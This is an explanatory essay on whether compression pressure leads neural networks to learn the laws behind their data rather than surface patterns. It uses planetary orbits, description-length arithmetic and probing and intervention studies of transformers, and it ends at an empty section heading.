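# Does compression pressure make neural networks learn the laws behind their data?

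## Surface patterns, underlying laws and compression

A neural network is a program that learns to make predictions from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A network that predicts well may have learned the rule that produced its examples, or only patterns that happen to accompany the rule in those examples. One long-standing idea is that compression, or pressure to store less information, favors learning the rule, because a short rule takes less information to store than a long list of patterns.

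Planetary orbits are a convenient test case because two different methods predict them well. Suppose a program receives a planet's position at regular intervals and has to predict the next one. It can fit an ellipse to all the positions so far and continue along the curve. Or it can compute the sun's pull on the planet and use that, with the two latest positions, to calculate the next. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) name the first method after Johannes Kepler, who found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and the second after Isaac Newton, who used gravity to explain the ellipses.

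Newton's method rests on an equation of motion. With the sun at the origin and r standing for the planet's position, the planet's acceleration is

d²r/dt² = −GM r / |r|³

where G is the gravitational constant and M the sun's mass. The pull therefore weakens with the square of the distance. Over a short time step Δt, the equation turns into a recipe for the next position:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

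The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line at its present speed, and the last term bends the path toward the sun. The calculation uses no position older than r(t − Δt). The ellipse method uses the whole history, since every extra position constrains the curve further. Both methods are accurate on an undisturbed orbit, so accuracy alone does not show which one a program uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network that predicted orbits very well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics to new tasks.

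The force equation is the generative law of these data, meaning the rule or process that produced them. The ellipse is a surface regularity, meaning a pattern that predicts the training data without reflecting the process behind them. The difference matters when conditions change. If another star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and predictions made by extending the ellipse would be wrong from then on. The force calculation would need only one more term, for the pull of the new star.

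The distinction between surface patterns and underlying laws is one of degree, though, and Kepler's ellipse is hard to call superficial. Queloz and Beckmann point out in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) that Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three compact laws. Astronomers could then replace a thick book of coordinates with a few numbers per planet, such as the length and elongation of its ellipse. Newton's laws went deeper because they also covered moons and comets. Freeborn adds in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) that Carl Friedrich Gauss's picture of a field spreading out evenly through three-dimensional space accounts for the inverse-square force that Newton had to take as given. What counts as a surface pattern thus depends on how deep an explanation one seeks. Experiments with simulated data mostly avoid this problem because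 the researchers wrote the generative law themselves.

### Inside a network

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The intermediate numbers, called internal activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training repeatedly measures the error in the network's predictions, called the training loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Much of the work on orbits uses transformers, the network design behind current language models. These transformers predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, called the context. The context length is the number of past observations a model can use for each prediction.

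A low training loss does not show that a network has found a rule. Freeborn recounts experiments from 2017 in which networks with millions of weights fitted random labels perfectly. There was no rule to find, so the networks could only have memorised the labels. The same kinds of network did well on new examples when they were trained on real labels.

For this reason researchers test networks on data kept out of training. A test is in-distribution if its data come from the same source as the training data, and off-distribution if its inputs are of a kind absent from training, such as longer sequences or changed physical parameters. The orbits that Liu and colleagues simulated have eccentricities (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a long thin ellipse) from 0 to 0.8. For a network trained on them, a new orbit with eccentricity 0.5 is in-distribution, and a comet's orbit at 0.97 is off-distribution.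 A network that has learned only a surface regularity can make no errors on in-distribution tests and still do badly on off-distribution ones.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal computation. A network has a mechanistic representation if it contains internal variables that correspond to those of the generative law and uses them to compute its predictions. For orbits, this would mean that some activations track the planet's distance and the force on it, and that the network uses these activations to predict the planet's position. The second condition is necessary because activations can contain information that has no effect on the output.

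Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested both conditions on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer on lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. To test the first condition, they trained a probe, a small second network that takes activations as its input, to predict what was on each square. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. To test the second, they altered the activations until the probe's prediction changed for one square, and the moves that the transformer predicted as legal changed to fit the altered board. So the transformer was using something like a board to predict moves.

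### Why prediction is compression

A fact of information theory links learning to compression. If a model assigns probability p to an outcome, the best code for that model records the outcome in −log₂ p bits (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026, *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*). An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015.

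Arithmetic coding lets a symbol take up a fraction of a bit. Sender and receiver hold the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per possible first symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. The sender then picks the segment for the symbol that occurred, divides it in the same way for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the message. The sender transmits only a binary fraction that identifies the final segment. Likely symbols barely shrink the segment, so they add few digits. According to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), rounding makes the code for a whole message at most two bits longer than −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the message.

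For example, a string of 10,000 binary digits might contain four times as many zeros as ones. Encoding it with a model that gives each digit probability 1/2 takes 10,000 bits. A model that gives zeros probability 0.8 uses about 0.32 bits for each zero and 2.32 for each one, or roughly 7,200 bits in total.

The usual training loss for language models is this same quantity, averaged over the data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that ordinary language-model training already aims at maximum compression, because lower loss means a shorter code. Networks that predict continuous positions usually minimise squared error instead, which is equivalent if we assume the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

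Delétang and colleagues also tested this on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The common file compressor gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its original size, while Llama 2, a language model from Meta with seven billion weights, reduced it to 8.9%.

But the receiver needs the model too. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, and when the researchers included those, the total came to about 1,409% of the original text's size. For a small transformer with 3.2 million weights, the same correction raised the figure only from 17.0% to 17.7%. Training loss measures how well a model compresses the data but leaves out the space needed to describe the model itself.

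### Counting the cost of the model

Kolmogorov complexity is the most general way to count everything. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with strings of 10,000 digits. One line of code can print "0001" repeated 2,500 times, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, which matters little for long strings but can matter a lot for short ones.

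Unfortunately no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Practical methods settle for a restricted set of candidate models and a two-part code, whose total length is

L(model) + L(data given model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model. The second is the number needed to state the data once the model is known, which is the sum of the −log₂ p values above. The total is the description length, and the minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimizes it.

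Grünwald applies this to a table of heights and the times that objects took to fall from them. One can avoid listing every time in full by stating the coefficients of the quadratic formula that expresses Newton's law, listing the heights, and adding the small deviations of the measured times from the formula. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with distinct heights and so remove the deviations, but its n coefficients take about as much room as the data. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large deviations to record. Memorising has the same fault as the polynomial, because the description of the model grows with the number of examples, whereas a law takes the same number of bits to state however many examples there are.

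It is less clear how to measure the first term for a neural network. The length of a model depends on the code chosen for models, and Grünwald warns that a careless choice makes the whole procedure arbitrary. Counting two bytes per weight is crude because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) therefore defines the length of a function as the length of its shortest description. By that definition, a network with billions of weights could still compute a function with a short description.

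### The hypothesis

Compression pressure is any training constraint that discourages a model from storing or using more information than it needs. A researcher can apply it to the input by cutting the context length to the last few observations, or to the internal state by forcing all information for a prediction through a narrow channel, called a bottleneck. The training procedure can also penalise the squared size of the weights (weight decay) or, more directly, the number of bits needed to state them. Finally, a researcher can raise the ratio of data to capacity, since a network cannot memorise a set of examples more varied than its weights have room for.

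These constraints may not all apply the same pressure. A penalty on the bits needed to describe the weights penalizes L(model) directly. A short context limits the input a model can use for each prediction, but the model could still have a very long description. Only experiments can settle whether all of these constraints push models in the same direction.

The hypothesis is that compression pressures push a network toward the generative law, and that this is good for safety. The first claim has a long history. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed that the ultimate model of a sequence is the shortest program that prints it. Queloz and Beckmann trace the idea from there to Ilya Sutskever, one of the main architects of modern language models, who has argued that compressing data very well requires extracting its hidden structure. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states the assumption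 behind such arguments, which is that a single consistent mechanism generated the data.

The hypothesis contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that compression pressure makes a network learn laws rather than surface regularities. The second is that a network that has learned a law generalises more safely than one that has not.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue for the first claim in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*. A model built on a coincidental pattern has to record an exception each time the pattern fails. If the conditions behind the data keep changing, the exceptions accumulate until the model takes more bits overall than a model of the stable mechanism would. The argument depends on those changing conditions and on the world consisting of fairly separate causal parts, some of which stay fixed while others vary. Dittrich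 and Kinne accept that without such conditions, compression can produce "compact fictions".

It is easy to compress data without learning any law behind it. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, which makes the book much shorter but teaches nobody anything about the planets. Freeborn mentions image classifiers that rely on texture or background, which compress their training data well as long as the background is correlated with the object.

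A network may also be unable to find the shortest description of its data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss pseudorandom number generators, short programs whose output looks like pure noise to any observer with realistic computing power. The law is tiny, but no amount of compression pressure will help a network find it. They also discuss Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but one with limited computing power may do better to learn the larger shapes that form on the grid and how they move, which means storing more but computing less. Pressure to reduce storage and pressure to reduce computation can therefore favour different models of the same data.

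The second claim is about what happens after a network has learned a law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model which computes forces should handle situations far outside its training data, while one that only fits a curve cannot. This is plausible if the network has learned the force law exactly, but it may have learned only an approximation that holds over the range of distances in its training data. Finzi and colleagues caution that their measure of how much structure a model has extracted does not guarantee that the structure is relevant to a given new task.

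Safety is a further requirement. Knowing a correct rule helps engineers predict how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has tested, but the rule does not determine what the system, or the people running it, will use the predictions for.

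## When the underlying law is the shorter description

The argument that compression pressure makes networks learn the laws behind their data assumes that the law is the shortest description of the data. A rough count of bits for planetary orbits shows when that is true. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A plain table of 100 positions along one orbit, with two coordinates per position and 20 bits per coordinate, takes 100 × 2 × 20 = 4,000 bits. Twenty bits give each coordinate a precision of about one part in a million.

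An ellipse gives a far shorter description. For planets that all circle the same way around a sun of known mass, it takes four numbers: the ellipse's length, its eccentricity, its direction, and the planet's starting place on it. At 20 bits each, they come to 80 bits. Computing the orbit from Newton's laws also takes 80 bits, with two numbers for the starting position and two for the starting velocity. The totals match because each starting position and velocity corresponds to one ellipse and one place on it. An unknown solar mass would add one number to both.

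Each method also needs a program that turns the four numbers into 100 positions, but one copy of the program works for every orbit. It isn't obvious which program is shorter. Newton's recipe is a line of arithmetic, while finding where a planet is on its ellipse at a given time requires solving an equation that has no simple exact solution.

Compression therefore rules out the table but barely separates Kepler from Newton on isolated orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained their network on such orbits, leaving out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny next to the sun's. A model could compress this data almost perfectly without computing any forces. Favouring Newton here requires a constraint on something other than description length, such as the number of past positions a model receives, which Liu and colleagues varied.

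### Adding a second body

Now suppose that a different second body pulls the planet slightly off its ellipse in each orbit. The ellipse code has to correct each coordinate, and if a correction takes 3 bits, the 200 coordinates of an orbit need 600 bits on top of the original 80. Newton's code needs no corrections, but it has to include the second body's mass, position and velocity, which are five more numbers, or 100 bits. The ellipse code now takes 680 bits per orbit and Newton's takes 180.

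A program that handles two bodies is also longer than the ellipse program. If it is 3,000 bits longer, the totals are as follows, not counting the ellipse program's own length.

| Orbits | Plain table | Ellipse with corrections | Newton with a second body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 680 | 3,180 |
| 6 | 24,000 | 4,080 | 4,080 |
| 100 | 400,000 | 68,000 | 21,000 |

The fuller law pays for itself after six orbits. In general, the break-even number of orbits is

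n* = (P_law − P_surface) / (b_surface − b_law)

where P is the length of each program and b is the number of bits each code needs per orbit. Beyond n* orbits, the law gives the shorter total. If the law saves nothing per orbit, a longer program never pays off. Networks trained on arithmetic show a similar threshold, a critical dataset size below which they memorise.

The number of observations per orbit also affects which description is shorter. With only 16 points, the corrections take 96 bits, which is less than the 100 bits for the second body, so the ellipse code stays shorter for any number of orbits. With 200 points, they take 1,200 bits, and the law becomes the shorter description during the third orbit. The number of bits needed to state a law's parameters also grows with the data, but slowly. Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that fitting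 k parameters to n observations adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. Quadrupling the number of observations therefore adds only about one bit per parameter, but it quadruples the number of bits needed for the corrections.

Ordinary training uses only the data it has, but Queloz and Beckmann propose that a mental model should minimise L(D_future | M) + λL(M), where D_future is the data still to come, M is the model and λ sets the weight on its length. On this view, a 3,000-bit law could be worth learning for someone who has seen two orbits but expects to see hundreds more.

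Newton's code would never be complete for the real solar system, which has moons, asteroids and comets. *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse* (2013) finds that planetary theory throughout its history has likewise combined highly compressed laws with a part that may be indefinitely complex.

### Precision and noise

The correction takes only three bits because the second body changes only the last few binary digits of the planet's recorded position. At 17 bits per coordinate instead of 20, the disturbance would be too small to record. The ellipse would then fit the data perfectly, and including the second body would only make the description longer. At 18 bits, the law that includes the second body would need about 27 orbits of data to save as many bits as it adds, and at 24 bits it would need fewer than three.

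Copernicus built planetary motions from a finite number of epicycles, circles that ride on other circles. According to *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, that number had to keep growing to give more precision. A program that computes the motions from Newton's laws hardly gets longer as precision rises, though it runs slower because it has to take smaller time steps.

Extra digits help only if they record the planet's motion rather than measurement error. Random errors can't be compressed, so both codes have to store them in full, and large errors can hide the disturbance altogether. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) studied how much noise it takes to hide a law. They added random noise to data generated from a known formula, then used a search program to look for formulas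 with a shorter description length than the true one.

In one test with 100 data points per dataset, the true formula was the shortest description of every dataset until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.6. Above 2, it was almost never the shortest. Above about 3, most of the formulas the search found were trivial, such as a constant. No other method could do better without outside information, because the data were no longer enough to identify the true formula.

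To estimate the threshold, they set the description length of the true formula equal to that of a constant. For large datasets this gives

s ≈ √( N⟨δ²⟩ / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) )

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise at the threshold, N is the number of data points, and ⟨δ²⟩ is the variance of the true function. Δ is the extra length of the true formula in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and k is its number of parameters. This is the earlier break-even calculation, solved for noise instead of the number of examples. Quadrupling the data roughly doubles the threshold noise. The estimate is an upper bound, because a third formula may beat the true one at a lower noise level.

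At high noise, the shortest formula was the wrong one, but it still predicted new data from the same range almost as well as possible. Short descriptions tend to have low in-distribution error, as generalisation bounds make precise, but a short description with low error may still not be the law.

Unlike random errors, systematic errors follow a rule that a model could learn instead of the correct one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of error using 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one set of training data, every incorrect solution contained its own random mistake. In another, the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type used the same false rule. Krestnikov measured the probability that trained transformers assigned to the correct solution, as a share of the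 total probability of that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

A network with 86 million weights scored 59.0% against random mistakes, though smaller ones scored below 50%. No network of any of these sizes reached 50% against the shared false rule. Description length can explain the difference. A model has to memorise random mistakes one at a time. But data with a shared false rule have two generative laws, only one of which is correct mathematics, and a model can store the false law once, in about as few bits as the true one.

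A more direct test did not support that explanation. Krestnikov made a false rule longer by having it add one of L stored numbers to a product, with L rising from 1 to 64. If networks prefer shorter rules, the correct answer's share should rise with L, but it was 55.6% at L = 1 and 51.3% at L = 64. Krestnikov concludes that compression motivated the experiments but that they did not establish it as the mechanism. However, the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. At an assumed 10 bits each, 64 stored numbers take 640 bits, or about half a bit for each of the roughly 1,300 problems scored, so the table would quickly save more bits than it takes to store.

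### The choice of description language

Program lengths depend on the language of the program. A program written in language B will run in language A if an interpreter for B comes first, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where the constant c is the length of the interpreter. This is the invariance theorem.

The constant can determine which description of the orbits is shorter. In a language with a built-in solver for equations of motion, the fuller law might take 300 extra bits instead of 3,000, and it would give the shorter description from the first orbit. In a language where it took 13,000 extra bits, it would need 26 orbits to make up the difference. Enough data will always make up the difference if the law saves bits on each orbit. It saves none on isolated orbits, so the language alone determines whether Kepler's or Newton's program is shorter for them.

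For a neural network, a prior plays the role of the language. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a setting with probability α takes −log₂ α bits to describe, so the choice of prior affects which functions have short descriptions. Some priors are much less arbitrary than others. The paper proves that universal two-part codes exist, meaning codes that are at most a constant longer than any other two-part code on any dataset. A universal code needs a class of models that can compute anything computable, and a prior under which each function takes about as many bits to describe as the shortest program that computes it.

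A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot meet the first condition exactly, though transformers can approach it as they grow. The constant becomes negligible only as datasets become more complex. A few hundred simulated orbits may well be too simple for that, in which case the shortest setting of the weights could reflect the prior more than the physics.

### Running time and epiplexity

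Description length also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. To find a planet's position on a distant date, Newton's program has to step through all the time in between, whereas the ellipse gives the position on any date in a single calculation. A transformer can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps for each item it predicts, so it may be unable to run a law that is short to describe but slow to compute.

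Finzi and colleagues build this limit into the two-part code. They consider only programs that can both generate data and calculate the data's probability within a time limit T. Among these, P* is the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the dataset X, and E is an average over the datasets that the source could produce. They then split the total in two:

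S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, and measures the structure that an observer with time T can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, and measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an endlessly repeated pattern has little of either. For disturbed orbits, Newton's program would be the best after six orbits if the time limit were generous. If the limit were too short to compute the motion step by step, the ellipse with corrections could remain the best no matter how many orbits there were.

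Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. Storing a network's weights directly would overstate the model's length. In their simpler method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each training example using the current network, and then both sides train on it, so the receiver ends up with the trained network without ever receiving its weights. The model's estimated length is the number of bits sent minus the number the trained network would need to encode the same examples. On a plot of training loss, this difference is the area between the curve and its final level, so it is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time. A second, more rigorous method trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network, but it typically takes 2 to 10 times as long.

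*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute to calculate and that training could optimise directly at each step. For now, epiplexity is more useful as a measurement than as a form of compression pressure.

The clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cells where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. The networks quickly learned rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, so its output counted as almost entirely random. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly and steadily, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, but the networks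 extracted very different amounts of structure from their output.

In a second experiment with rule 54, one group of models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while another wrote out the row at every fourth step, which let them apply the rule in stages. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. These models were probably learning larger moving patterns, like those in the Game of Life, and what happens when the patterns collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the staged models suddenly gave the shorter description, and both the total length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the rule itself, though they infer this from the drop in length, not from inspecting the networks. Writing out only two, four or eight stages gave no advantage,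 so the rule gave the shorter description only when a model had enough computing power and enough intermediate steps to apply it.

Predicting data can also require more than the law that generated it. In another test, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Producing this data only takes running the rule and deleting some cells, but a network that predicts the result has to work out what the missing cells could have been. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and epiplexity grew too. The shortest workable predictor was therefore longer than the program that produced the data.

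A longer model may even be more useful. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final board, and others on the same games with the board first. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the board-first order gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first models were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

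Finzi and colleagues also compared equal amounts of text, chess and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, and over 99% of the information in the images was random detail. They accept that a simulation of basic physics might describe such data in a much shorter program, but they expect it to need more computation than any physically possible observer could perform. The shortest description of text or images that a network could use would therefore probably consist of higher-level regularities, such as grammar or the shapes of objects.

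## Testing whether a model has learned the law

A network can predict ordinary orbits accurately either by computing forces or by extending ellipses. To help tell which it does, researchers can read a variable from its activations, train it on a new task and see how it generalises, alter the variable inside the network, or change the physical conditions. The later tests in this list generally rule out more alternatives, but all four can mislead.

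### Reading a variable from the activations

The simplest test is a linear probe. Researchers feed a trained network many inputs, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a vector w and a constant b so that

q̂ = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to a quantity q whose true values they know, such as the sun's pull on the planet. The network's own weights stay fixed. On inputs held out from the fit, the usual score is

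R² = 1 − Σ(q − q̂)² / Σ(q − q̄)²

where q̄ is the average of q. A score of 1 means that the probe reproduces q exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always answering with the average.

Researchers keep probes simple because a probe with several layers could calculate the force from the planet's position, even if the network had not. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself learns. They also trained the probe on a task with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as multi-layer probes and more selective.

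Selectivity also depends on the activations, though, because activations that identify each word make random labels easier to learn for any probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe did so well on random labels that it looked like the least selective in the comparison, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of physics in video generators, includes both checks. Its linear probes for object positions scored 0.71 on the trained video network Wan and 0.39 on a version with random weights in its main part. Small multi-layer probes scored 0.88 on the trained network and 0.77 on the random one. All these scores fell to about zero with shuffled labels, so shuffling alone would not have shown how well the probes score on a random network.

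Orbits raise the same problem. If the sun's mass never changes, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input. A probe may therefore recover the force from a network that never uses it to make predictions.

A low probe score doesn't show that a network is unable to represent a variable. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a network on sequences that depended on a hidden coefficient, and probes could not read the coefficient from any part of the network tested. Tracking the coefficient would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis made it an explicit training target, the same kind of network learned it from the same data. This exploratory result comes from one environment, but it fits the bit-counting argument that a network gains little by learning a regularity that saves few bits.

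### Adapting to new tasks

Vafa and colleagues tested how a network uses what it has already learned when it is trained on a new task. A learner that sees only a few examples has to generalize from them, and the kinds of functions it tends to choose are its inductive bias. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics would choose functions of mass, position and velocity, and a network that has learned the mechanics should do the same.

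They trained their orbit network, a transformer with 109 million weights, on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network learned to predict the next bins much as a language model predicts the next word. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was roughly 1,000 times smaller. According to the paper's appendix, the simulator computed the orbits by solving Kepler's equation for each planet's position on its ellipse.

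The inductive bias probe is easiest to follow on their lattice task, where a walker moves left or right, or stays put, on a line of five positions. The input is a list of moves and the state is the walker's final position. The researchers assigned each position a random output, 0 or 1. They then fine-tuned a copy of the network, meaning that they trained it further, on 100 examples of move lists with their outputs, and recorded its answers for other lists. They repeated this with 100 different datasets. Two measures summarise the answers:

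R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)) for inputs x and x′ in the same state

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) for inputs in different states

Here m is the fine-tuned network, and the probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, by giving the same answer to different routes that end at the same position. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing, so neither measure is enough alone.

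Planets can be in infinitely many states, so for orbits they used a continuous version of the test. The outputs were linear functions of six numbers describing the masses, relative position and relative velocity. They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that received those six numbers directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. A new transformer trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses did about as badly.

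They then fine-tuned the original transformer to predict the force itself. On our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, its predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of two-body systems and ran symbolic regression on the results. Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including

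F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance at all. The cosines probably have no physical meaning, since cosine was one of the few functions available to the search and no short formula may have fitted well. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that received the true state.

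Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on the lattice and on Othello. The recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM) and the state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) carry a summary of fixed size from one step to the next, while the transformer can look back at every earlier item. A fixed-size summary is a form of compression pressure, so one might expect the first four networks to follow the state more closely than the transformer.

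| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, the transformer scored lowest on both measures, below all the models that keep a fixed-size summary. But on Othello, the transformer was the best at respecting state and second worst at distinguishing it, while the LSTM was last on both. The transformer also beat both recurrent networks when the researchers fine-tuned all five models to predict which player had more pieces on the board. Its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 79.2% for the RNN and 90.1% for the LSTM. Only Mamba-2 did better, at 97.0%. These results therefore show no general advantage for a fixed-size summary.

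Training on Othello games lowered D-IB below its untrained level in all five network designs and barely changed the transformer's R-IB, which went from 0.71 to 0.70. Yet more than 99% of each trained network's top predictions were legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation in Othello, where two different boards can allow the same set of next moves. All five networks were more likely to treat such boards alike than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seem to group boards by what matters for predicting the next move, which is less information than the full board state.

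#### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit transformer had learned about forces and that fine-tuning erased this knowledge. They repeated the experiment and fitted a linear probe to the frozen network. On 50 test sets with physical parameters outside the training range, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05. A linear fit to the raw input coordinates reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to predict linearly.

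They trace part of the damage to the fine-tuning data, which included only one stellar mass, while the pre-training data included many. During fine-tuning, the deeper layers lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass, which was constant. This could explain the poor results on our solar system. It can't explain the odd force formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars.

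Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. A linear probe for the supernova's energy had an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. The network had presumably learned the new task during fine-tuning.

The two results are compatible, since a network can contain information about the force without using it to learn a new task. Both experiments lack a useful control. Internò and colleagues do not report a comparison with an untrained transformer for orbits, so some of the 0.91 may come from the network's design. Vafa and colleagues compared their transformer with an oracle that received the state directly and had no earlier training for fine-tuning to overwrite. Applying the same fine-tuning to a transformer known to compute forces would show whether the test can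 detect the law when it is present.

### Altering the variable

An intervention changes a variable inside the network to see whether the output changes as the law implies. Unlike the other two methods, it directly tests whether the network uses the variable.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, compared this test with probing on a simple task. They trained 25 small transformers to infer a slope w from examples of y = wx and apply it to a new x. Probes could read w, or a simple function of it, from many of the larger ones. The researchers then edited the activations to make each transformer behave as if w were 0.5. The edit worked in four transformers, worked partially in five and failed in the other 16.

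They also studied a mass on a spring. Multiplying its present position and velocity by a 2 × 2 matrix, called a matrix exponential, gives the next position and velocity exactly. Two other methods approximate the motion, one with a truncated series and the other by combining several earlier steps. Probes found the matrices for all three methods, with best scores of 0.84 for the exact method and about 0.67 for each of the others. To see which method the networks used, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with values computed from one method's matrix alone. With the exact method, 18 of 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, and their errors were about ten times smaller than with the other methods.

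The other two matrices were probably by-products of the exact method. When the researchers made artificial activations from the exact method alone, probes for those two matrices scored about as well as they did on the real networks. For springs that lose energy to friction, the evidence for any of the methods was much weaker.

A network can also get the same variable from more than one source. Vakalis built a task in which a variable could be learned either from single images or from changes over time, and either source was enough on its own. When both were available, the network used single images, even when losing the information from changes over time would have raised the training loss more. Vakalis could detect this only by removing one source at a time from the trained network.

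A failed intervention is hard to interpret, because the edit may have missed the part of the network that matters or produced activations that never occur in normal use. A successful one needs to be compared with controls, and *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to have a different effect from no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. The effect should also last over the network's later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of world models, networks that simulate an environment, did not test this by making a single change to an internal state and following the predictions that came after.

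#### A pendulum's energy

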